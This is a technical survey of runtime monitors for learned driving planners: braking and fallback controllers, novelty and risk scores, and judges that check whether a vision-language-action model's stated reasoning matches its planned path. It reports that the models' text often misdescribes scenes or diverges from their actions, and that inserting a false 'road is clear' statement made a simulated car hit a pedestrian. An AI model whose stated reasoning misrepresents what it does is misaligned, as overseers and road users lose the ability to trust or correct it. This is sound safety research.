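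## Closed-loop tests: monitors that brake or hand over control

When an alarm triggers the brakes, the monitor changes the drive it is monitoring. At the junction, a car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres in half a second, so an alarm half a second late can make the car stop in the van's lane instead of before it.

Braking also changes the monitor's later inputs. After a hard stop, the planner continues from a position that is rare in recordings of human driving, so its tokens and plans may differ from those in the monitor's training data.

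A monitor that can stop the car at any step has many chances to stop it needlessly. In the simulated runs that Xiong and colleagues recorded, UniAD planned about 11 times per run. If false alarms were independent, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 10% per step would stop about 70% of harmless runs of that length. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the share would be lower, but still well above 10%.

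### Braking to a standstill in NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) models its dangerous scenes on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Its simulator learns each scene from the sensor data of a real drive and can then add a vehicle to it.

Xiong and colleagues paired 14 nuScenes scenes with hazards to make 20 test scenarios. The hazard was a stationary obstacle in ten scenarios, a vehicle approaching from the front in five and a vehicle approaching from the side in five. They ran each scenario 50 times with UniAD's optimiser switched on. The car followed the recorded drive for the first two or three planning steps, and then UniAD took control. A monitor trained on other scenes scored every later step.

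When the monitor's score first exceeded the threshold, a stopping controller took over and kept the brakes on until the end of the run. The controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared but eases off below 4 metres per second, so a car travelling at 8 metres per second needs about 6.7 metres to stop. Because the monitor acts only once, it never has to score situations that its own braking created.

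The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Hazard | UniAD alone | Rule-based overlap check | RiskMonitor-T (tokens) | RiskMonitor-G (tokens and geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Frontal | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Across all 1,000 runs, the collision rate fell from 57.1% to 25.3% with the overlap check, 21.4% with RiskMonitor-T and 17.9% with RiskMonitor-G. Half of these runs had a stationary obstacle. In an average that gives each hazard equal weight, the overlap check, which has no access to UniAD's tokens, achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor-G's reduction.

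NeuroNCAP's own baseline shows why the plan and the predictions matter. It brakes when UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead of the car. With this baseline, the car collided in 9.6% of the runs with a stationary obstacle, but in every frontal and side run. A vehicle approaching from the side may enter the corridor too late for the car to brake, but a monitor can detect earlier that the vehicle's predicted path crosses the car's planned path.

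A monitor's score on individual steps did not determine how useful its braking was. On recorded steps from the same simulator, the overlap check had an AUROC of 0.798 and RiskMonitor-T 0.776, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet braking on RiskMonitor-T's alarms led to fewer collisions than braking on the overlap check's. Only the first alarm in a run matters here, so a monitor can miss most dangerous steps and still prevent the crash if one early step's score passes the threshold.

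### Why tokens alone did better against oncoming vehicles

Stopping is a weak response to an oncoming vehicle. If a car at 8 metres per second and a van at 10 drive towards each other, stopping the car removes less than half of the closing speed, and the van can still hit it. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), a paper on a driving model trained on video, describes a second NeuroNCAP score that gives credit for a lower impact speed. Xiong and colleagues report only collision rates, which count a gentle contact the same as a crash at full speed.

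Surprisingly, RiskMonitor-T avoided more frontal collisions than RiskMonitor-G, even though RiskMonitor-G has all of the same tokens. UniAD's predictions may be part of the reason. The overlap check relies entirely on these predictions and prevented almost no frontal collisions, so the predicted paths apparently gave little timely warning. RiskMonitor-G may have learned to rely on relative positions that were misleading in these scenes.

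RiskMonitor-T may also have stopped the car earlier because its thresholds made it quicker to raise an alarm. Xiong and colleagues divided the scenes into five groups and chose a separate threshold for each group, using other scenes. In four of the five frontal scenes, RiskMonitor-T used thresholds that had raised alarms on 23% to 25% of the harmless steps in those other scenes, compared with 6% to 14% for RiskMonitor-G's thresholds.

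The difference could also come from very few scenes. The two monitors differ by 12 percentage points, or 30 of 250 frontal runs, and each frontal scene accounts for 50 runs that begin in much the same way. A different outcome in one scene could therefore shift the frontal collision rate by up to 20 points. The same caution applies to RiskMonitor-G's lead in side collisions, and Xiong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either result.

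### What needless braking costs

Every scenario in this experiment is dangerous, so braking is nearly always the right decision. The score also does not reward reaching a destination, so a monitor that stopped the car at the first step of every run would probably have done well. Xiong and colleagues point out that with only dangerous scenarios, they could not evaluate braking where collisions are rare or measure its effect on how smoothly the car drives. They present the braking as a proof of concept.

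Measuring false alarms requires scenes in which the car should keep going. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) includes many such scenes in its simulations of crossing traffic. Its monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 cases with an avoidable collision, missing 24.2% of them. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.12%), or about one in 90. At that rate, a city driver might experience a needless emergency stop every few days.

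The same paper tested the monitor behind a braking vehicle, where it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that test included just 18 harmless cases, and the monitor braked in four of them. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the monitor would brake needlessly behind other vehicles.

Braking can also cause a different collision. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a learned driving network. A separate object detector finds the nearest obstacle along the planned path. If the obstacle is *d* metres away and the car is closing in at *c* metres per second, the brake computes the space it has left and the braking it needs:

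*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*

*a* = *c*² / (2*g*)

The 2.5 metres is the gap the car should leave when it stops, and the 0.4 seconds allows for delay. The brake acts if *a* exceeds 3 metres per second squared or if no space is left. With *c* = 8, the car continues at a gap of 20 metres (*a* = 2.2) and brakes at 15 metres (*a* = 3.4).

Hiratsuka and colleagues ran 150 scenes twice in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator from NVIDIA. With the brake, the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11, but the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 24. The combined total fell from 49 to 35, a much smaller reduction than for at-fault collisions alone. In the first set of runs, three scenes that the car had completed with full marks without the brake ended in an at-fault collision with it.

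Making the brake less sensitive also meant it could miss obstacles to the side. To reduce needless braking, the researchers had it ignore obstacles more than 1.3 metres to either side of the planned path. In the first set of runs, 12 at-fault collisions remained, and six of them involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side that came within 1.3 metres of the path too late or never. The researchers had also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may do worse on new ones. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Its braking rule removed three at-fault collisions but made the car lose its full score in one other scene.

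### REDOUBT: unfamiliar scenes and risky plans

A monitor can also warn because the scene is unfamiliar, even if the plan appears safe. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine a novelty score with a separate estimate of how risky the planner's decision is. They tested the monitor on the planners PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope. These planners receive a list of road users and a map, whereas UniAD receives camera images. A scene encoder turns the list and map into a vector, which is the internal state that REDOUBT reads.

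The novelty score uses flow matching, a method from image generation. A network learns a velocity field *u*, which gradually moves random points from a simple distribution *p*₀, a mixture of bell curves, until they are distributed like the vectors of familiar scenes. To score a new scene with vector *z*₁, the monitor runs this motion backwards to find the starting point *z*₀ and computes

log *p*(*z*₁) = log *p*₀(*z*₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·*u*(*z*ₜ) d*t*

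where ∇·*u*, the divergence, measures how fast the motion spreads neighbouring points apart. Suppose each scene were a single number and the motion doubled every distance. A scene at 3 would have started at 1.5, and its density would be half the density of the simple distribution at 1.5, because the same points now cover twice the space. A low density means that the scene is unfamiliar. The final score also takes into account the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

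The risk estimate comes from another network. During training, it learns from a penalty based on the distance between the planned path and nearby obstacles. The method covers the car with circles of radius *R* and, for a circle whose centre is *d* metres from the nearest obstacle, adds

max(0, exp(*R* − *d*) − 1)

at each time step. The penalty is zero when the circle is clear of the obstacle and grows quickly as they overlap. A similar penalty applies to leaving the drivable area, but it grows in a straight line. The network learns to predict whether the average penalty passes a threshold. This gives Wang, Zhou and colleagues a label without having to wait for crashes. (Their printed formula adds the planner's confidence to the predicted risk. It makes sense only if the normalisation reverses the sign of one of them.)

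Combining the two estimates gives four cases, of which REDOUBT treats only one as safe. The examples are from the paper.

| Scene | Certain decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Safe: driving straight through an intersection | Unsafe: turning left in dense traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Unsafe: turning across traffic in a type of scene absent from training | Unsafe: drifting off the drivable area at a drop-off point |

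A monitor using only a novelty score would miss the familiar left turn. With only a risk estimate, it would miss the turn across traffic, where the planner is confident even though it hasn't learned from similar scenes.

The researchers used nuPlan, a collection of driving scenarios with its own simulator. They sorted its 73 scenario types by frequency, trained the planners only on the more common half and counted the rest as unfamiliar. Other road users react to the car in some closed-loop tests but not in others. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four planners, with the best competing method's score in brackets.

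| Task | Open loop | Closed loop, no reaction | Closed loop, with reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising unfamiliar scenario types | 0.852 (0.757) | 0.830 (0.755) | 0.821 (0.757) |
| Predicting at-fault collisions | Not tested | 0.727 (0.599) | 0.757 (0.657) |
| Predicting departures from the drivable area | Not tested | 0.775 (0.599) | 0.795 (0.671) |

An open-loop test also measured how well REDOUBT could find plans that strayed from the human driver's path. The test replaced plans with the human path one at a time, starting with the one with the highest predicted error, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. For PlanTF, this average was 0.263, compared with 0.239 for a perfect order and 0.282 for the best competing method. REDOUBT was also closest to the perfect order on the other three planners.

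REDOUBT is clearly better than its competitors, but its collision predictions are too weak for automatic braking. A threshold that caught 95% of the at-fault collisions would also flag 58% of the other drives when road users react and 63% when they do not. The competing method for predicting collisions used only the planner's confidence, so the comparison does not show whether REDOUBT would beat a check of the planned path against nearby road users.

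The two estimates together identified 90.5% of "potential unsafe" cases, compared with 65.7% for the better of two single methods. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drove without a violation. Familiar scenes with a violation contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the combined monitor, which matters because a monitor that flagged every scene would have identified 100% of the cases.

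REDOUBT adds 3 to 11 milliseconds to each planning step, which normally takes 50 milliseconds. The paper suggests using the monitor's warnings to request a takeover, but the tests did not include one. The monitor only scored the planners as they drove in closed loop.

### Argus: taking control and handing it back

Stopping at every alarm may keep a car safe for a moment but block the road. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that transfers control from the learned planner to a simpler driving program until the danger has passed. The monitor reads the planned trajectory but not the planner's tokens or its predictions of other road users. A separate perception network, BEVFormer, locates nearby vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles from the camera images.

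Argus predicts the motion of the car and other vehicles over the next three seconds with a simple model of steering and acceleration, taking the car's own steering and acceleration from the plan. It assumes that pedestrians keep the same speed and direction. To allow for prediction errors, it enlarges the vehicles' outlines over the three seconds, up to 130% of the original size for the car and 200% for other vehicles. Argus records a hazard if two outlines overlap and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future from one check to the next. It also checks whether the car has ignored a stop signal or stopped without a valid reason.

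In the setting the researchers chose, the fallback takes over only when four of the last five checks show a collision or stop-signal hazard. It then plans a route around obstacles and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that slows a car as it approaches the vehicle ahead. The planner gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

The tests used the CARLA simulator and three planners: UniAD, VAD and TCP, a smaller end-to-end planner. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes with difficult interactions, Argus more than doubled the share of routes that each planner completed in time and without a violation.

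| Planner | Routes completed without violation | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| TCP alone / with Argus | 14.6% / 32.7% | 8.23 / 4.31 |
| UniAD alone / with Argus | 14.1% / 39.6% | 10.66 / 4.90 |
| VAD alone / with Argus | 17.3% / 39.1% | 10.67 / 5.16 |

The paper's headline figure is a 150% increase in driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. The 150% is the average of a 54% increase on Bench2Drive and a 247% increase on 20 much longer routes. The 54% is a better guide to what Argus achieved, because scores on the long routes rose only from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no planner completed any of those routes without a violation, with or without Argus.

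Perception errors explain only some of the failures. When Argus had perfect information about the surroundings, UniAD completed 52.3% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation but still had 3.90 collisions per kilometre. The paper's proof that the car remains safe under Argus assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of how vehicles move. Since collisions remained with perfect perception, other assumptions evidently failed in the simulator. One likely reason is that other vehicles do not hold the same steering and acceleration for three seconds.

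The researchers define a takeover as necessary if there is a violation within the next three seconds. About 64% of Argus's takeovers met this definition, and takeovers preceded 94% of violations. These numbers are hard to interpret in closed loop because if a takeover prevents a collision, there is no collision to show that the takeover was necessary. The researchers may have used violations from drives without Argus, but they don't explain how they handled this problem.

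Taking over too readily also made the driving worse. In a smaller test of UniAD on ten routes, a version of Argus that took over after a single bad check did so before every violation, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary and the car completed three routes. When Argus required four bad checks out of five, it still took over before every violation, 67% of its takeovers were necessary, and the car completed six routes. When it required eight out of ten, it took over before only half of the violations and the car completed two routes.

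The fallback mattered as much as the monitor. On the same ten routes, Wang, Lu and colleagues kept the monitor but replaced the full fallback with the plain Intelligent Driver Model, which follows only the vehicle ahead and does not steer around obstacles. UniAD's driving score fell from 83.6 to 52.9. The full fallback may be difficult to reproduce on a road, however, because its speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres allow on dry asphalt.

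Argus's delays would also matter more on a road. The hazard check took about 365 milliseconds, nearly all of it for BEVFormer, and the fallback took another 12. With perfect information from the simulator, the hazard check took only 4 milliseconds. The check runs in parallel with UniAD, which took 535 milliseconds per plan, so it does not slow the planner. But if a real car made one check per plan at that pace, four bad checks in a row would take at least 1.6 seconds, more than half of the three seconds that Argus looks ahead.

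*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses rules to check each planned trajectory against a separately detected scene. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing, and the same rules check the result. Adding the system to UniAD and two other planners raised their scores on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of rare situations. However, the car sometimes avoided a collision but then got stuck because the system found no manoeuvre that passed the rules.

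### The TUM supervisor: checks on embedded hardware

Argus ran on a server with four graphics cards. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) instead ran a trajectory monitor on the kind of small processor that carmakers use for safety functions. The monitor, developed at TUM, runs on a separate unit from the driving software and treats that software as a black box. They aim to certify the monitor instead of the planner, as in Koopman and Wagner's design.

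The supervisor checks whether a car could physically follow the plan. For example, the path's curvature must not exceed tan(δ)/*L*, where δ is the largest steering angle and *L* is the distance between the axles. If a car has a steering limit of 35 degrees and 2.9 metres between its axles, the supervisor rejects any path with a turning radius below about 4.1 metres. It also checks acceleration and how quickly the path bends. The supervisor also raises an alarm if no new plan arrives within a set time, which could mean the planning software has crashed.

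On an 800-megahertz ARM processor, checking one trajectory took 1.10 milliseconds on average and at most 1.20. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.53. For a safety function, the slower processor is the better choice because its worst case is shorter and more predictable. Delays in passing messages to the supervisor varied more, and Moller and colleagues have yet to solve that problem.

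This version runs quickly because it checks so little. It does not check the plan against other road users, so it would accept a smooth left turn into the van's path. It had also run only on prerecorded trajectories and had no fallback, although the researchers plan to add an obstacle check and a backup manoeuvre.

### Why these results do not give a ranking

| Design | What the monitor reads | Test | Reaction | Main result |
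|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMonitor-G | Tokens, planned and predicted trajectories | UniAD in NeuroNCAP | Brake and stay stopped | Collision rate falls from 63.9% to 23.7% |
| REDOUBT | Internal state | Four planners in nuPlan | None | AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 for at-fault collisions |
| Argus | Planned trajectory and separate perception | Three planners in CARLA | Fallback driver, then return of control | Routes without violation rise from 14–17% to 33–40% |
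| TUM supervisor | Planned trajectory | Prerecorded trajectories | None yet | 1.1 milliseconds per check |

UniAD is the only planner that appears in two of the tests where the monitor triggers a reaction. RiskMonitor-G cut its collision rate by 63%, and Argus cut its collisions per kilometre by 54%. But one version of UniAD was trained on real drives and the other on simulated ones, and the hazards were different. The tests also use different criteria for success. A car that stops and stays stopped does well in NeuroNCAP, but in the Argus tests it would count as stalled and would not complete its route.

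The reported delays are also hard to compare. REDOUBT reports 3 to 11 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, excluding perception because its planners receive a finished list of road users. Argus reports 365 milliseconds, almost all of it spent on perception.

Only the NeuroNCAP experiment compares a monitor that reads tokens with one that reads paths while keeping the planner, scenes and brakes the same. But the monitors' thresholds had different false-positive rates, and no learned monitor used geometry without tokens. A fair ranking would also require testing the monitors in ordinary driving, with thresholds set so that each causes the same number of needless interventions.

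## Human-labelled cases: checking a model's stated reasoning against its planned path

Most of the failure labels so far were computed with formulas, such as one for the gap between two outlines. People can also judge plans directly. Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, output both a planned trajectory and a short written explanation of the next manoeuvre, so the two can be compared.

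Suppose such a model approaches the junction and writes that it will slow down for the oncoming van, but its path turns left without slowing. A monitor can detect this mismatch without data on the van's position. But it can't catch the error if the model misses the van and writes that the junction is clear, because the text and the path then match.

### Why the text is not internal state

Researchers have studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo more than any other model. Each of its training texts links one driving decision to its causes, such as stopping because a light is red (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025).

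The text is an output, and the planned trajectory need not depend on it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that the trajectory decoder reads the language model's cache, not the finished text. The cache is internal state that stores the vectors computed while the model processed the images and generated the words, so the decoder can use information about the scene that does not pass through the text.

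An engineer who trusts the model's stated reasoning can therefore look for the wrong fault. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its stated reasoning reports no obstacles.

### How often the text was reliable

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether the text could still serve as a specification for the path. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, on scenes reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 pairs, each with a text and a 6.4-second trajectory. They chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scenes and decisions, so the rates below do not describe ordinary driving.

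A text counted as reliable if it met three criteria:

- The reasons it gives are accurate and visible in the camera images.
- The manoeuvre it describes is safe.
- The reasons plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

Two of the researchers labelled the cases, judging reliability without looking at the trajectory. Both labelled the first 20 pairs to refine the criteria. One then labelled the other 130, and the second independently labelled 10 of those. They agreed on reliability in nine of the ten cases, and in all ten on whether the trajectory matched the text and whether it was safe. With only ten cases, even perfect agreement is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

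Fifty of the 150 texts were unreliable. Of these, 43 misdescribed the scene, for example by citing a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Seven described an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent. Some texts failed two criteria.

The texts were most reliable for routine driving, such as keeping to a lane (61 of 75) or following another vehicle (40 of 52). They were reliable in only 16 of 42 lane changes, 3 of 10 accelerations to overtake and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. In these manoeuvres, a mistake about another road user can easily cause a collision.

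Among the 100 pairs with reliable text, 26 trajectories did not carry out the manoeuvre described. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) reports worse figures for the older Alpamayo-R1. The model's text matched the scene 42.5% of the time, and the text's average consistency with the action was 48.3%. That study used keywords and fixed rules about motion, so the difference does not show that the newer model is better.

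### Three ways to detect a mismatch

Yu and colleagues built three monitors and tested them on the 100 pairs with reliable text. The simplest converts the text and the trajectory into labels from a fixed list of manoeuvres, using a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the trajectory. It raises an alarm unless every manoeuvre in the text also appears in the trajectory, in the same order.

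The second monitor gives the text and the trajectory to a judge, usually a large language model, which can interpret wording that is not in the dictionary. The judge receives the trajectory as points 0.8 seconds apart, with the car's speed and acceleration, and scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The positions are relative to the direction the car was facing at the start, so the judge cannot tell whether a sideways movement comes from the manoeuvre or from a bend in the road.

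The third monitor adds positions relative to the lane. For each possible route on a detailed map, it computes *e*ₖ, the sideways distance of each planned point *k* from the route's centre. It then selects the route with the smallest Σ *e*ₖ² and gives the judge the distances from that route.

In one case, Alpamayo's text described moving slightly left to avoid a bin that stuck out into the lane. The planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the judge given raw positions raised an alarm. But the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the path went from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, a 1.5-metre shift in the direction the text described. Given these lane-relative positions, the judge correctly accepted the plan.

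The monitor selects the route that best fits the path, so a car that takes the wrong turning can still stay close to the centre of the selected lane. The judge also receives the route's change of direction, and has to use it to detect such an error.

Yu and colleagues summarised the results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

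A monitor that flagged all 100 pairs would have a precision of 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.41. The label-matching monitor did worse, with an F1 of 0.38. The table shows the results for the other two monitors with four judges.

| Judge | Raw positions: mismatches caught (of 26) / false alarms (of 74) | F1 | With lane positions: mismatches caught / false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
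| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 / 28 | 0.58 | 23 / 16 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 / 16 | 0.62 | 21 / 7 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 / 15 | 0.61 | 21 / 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 / 28 | 0.56 | 23 / 22 | 0.65 |

Lane positions helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did better with them than the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did without them. Yu and colleagues also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new information, which may explain some of the gain.

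Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. Other errors occurred because the judge received no information about other road users, so it could not properly check a text about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead.

### Mismatches and unsafe plans

The labellers judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). If mismatch and safety were unrelated, an association this strong would occur in about one in 1,000 samples of this size. But one person assigned most of the labels for both mismatch and safety, so their judgement of one may have influenced their judgement of the other.

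To find more unsafe plans, Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes. They obtained 15 more unsafe plans with reliable text, and 5 of those plans matched their text. For instance, the text can be right that the car should move around a parked lorry, while the plan starts the movement too late. The labels were less certain for this set, because the second labeller agreed on reliability in only 13 of 19 candidate cases and on consistency in 14 of 18.

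False alarms are a serious problem if the aim is to find unsafe plans. On the 100 pairs, the best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28% of its alarms were for unsafe plans. Better detection of mismatches would hardly help, because most mismatches were harmless. Even if the monitor had flagged exactly the pairs that people labelled as mismatches, only 27% of its alarms would have been for unsafe plans. In ordinary driving, where unsafe plans are rarer, that percentage would probably be much lower.

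The need for reliable text is another limitation. The full set of 150 pairs contained 17 unsafe plans, but 8 of them came with unreliable text and were left out of the monitor tests. The researchers screened the texts by hand, but a car would need to do this automatically, mostly by checking the text against the scene. That check would need a source of perception that does not share the model's mistakes.

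Two monitors that do not use the text did worse on the 100 pairs. The better version of SelfOracle, the image-based monitor from the lane-keeping studies, flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans with 16 false alarms. A rule that checks for road users within two seconds' travel flagged 4 with 33 false alarms. Both are weak competitors, and the study does not compare text with the best trajectory-based checks because AlpaSim does not provide some of the information that a monitor like Argus needs, such as the state of traffic lights.

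Most of the judges are also too slow. Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times per second, but Qwen3.5-4B typically took 30.5 seconds to check one, much longer than the 6.4 seconds the plan covers. Jev 1.14 took about 0.1 seconds because it outputs a probability for each score instead of generating text, but it raised the most false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row increased the precision of Qwen3.5-4B from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

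### Whether the text influences the plan

A mismatch between the text and the path can be a useful warning even if the text doesn't influence the path. A match is harder to interpret, since the two may agree only because both depend on the same images. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for the text to reflect how the model chose its action. Testing whether the text influences the path requires changing the text and observing what happens to the path.

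In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the stated reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, the vehicle covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds when they replaced the model's text with one about a car ahead. When a pedestrian stood near the kerb, the car always stopped with the model's own text, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials when they inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

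A monitor that compared the text with the path would have raised no alarm in the pedestrian trials, because accelerating is consistent with text describing a clear road. An error in the text can more easily produce a dangerous plan that agrees with it when the text has a stronger influence on the plan.

ORION, another vision-language-action model, showed the opposite pattern. Its text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but the meaning of the text had little effect on the planned path. Real text associated with braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average, while repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

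CARLA's images are unlike the real driving that Alpamayo learned from, which may have made the model rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect on Alpamayo as an upper bound. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recorded real drives. The researchers rewrote the decision in the text and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5's planned path moved by 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth as much as when they blanked the cameras.

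Manalu and colleagues call the connection between text and action weak, but Nguyen and colleagues call it strong for Alpamayo 1.5. The results are compatible because blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. The same rewriting moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

Manalu and colleagues also found that in the 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times. But they judged direction by the sideways position of the path's last point. By that measure, the correct leftward movement around the bin would count as a contradiction, so the true agreement may be higher.

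Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after training with rewards, and found that the paths often became more accurate even when the text stayed the same or got worse. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports that Alpamayo models detect a hazard and correctly write that the car should slow down, but usually plan too little braking to avoid a collision. A text monitor is well suited to detecting this kind of failure.

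### Changes in the text as a warning

A monitor could also check whether the text changes when the images get worse. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to the camera images from 1,996 recorded scenes and ran Alpamayo-R1 on the original and altered images. When the text changed, the path differed by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it did not. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path and correspond to typical differences of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point.

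Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the text as an alarm and any path difference above 5 metres as unsafe. With the mildest noise, the alarm caught 79% of the unsafe cases, with a false-positive rate of 4%. With the strongest noise, it caught 63%, with a false-positive rate of 27%. But 5 metres on this measure is only about 0.6 metres per point, so many of the "unsafe" plans may have been harmless. The method also requires a clean copy of each image, which a car in fog does not have. They suggest comparing the texts from consecutive frames instead, but have not yet tested this.

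### Probes of these models' activations

None of these text monitors shows how much access to activations would help. Advani and colleagues found no clear gain from activations for a planner without language. The equivalent test for Alpamayo would add its activations to a monitor that already has the text, path and ego state.

Researchers have begun to examine the activations of driving models that use language, but for other purposes. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses linear probes to test whether such models represent speed internally and compares the results with the models' written answers. *What Do They See?* (2026) traces how much attention Alpamayo 1 gives to particular objects as it moves from text to trajectory.

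Runtime probes are more developed in robotics than in driving. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains linear probes on a robot-control model's activations to serve as a runtime monitor, and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses probes to predict failures. No published study appears to test both such a probe and a monitor that reads the model's stated reasoning and planned path on the same driving failures.
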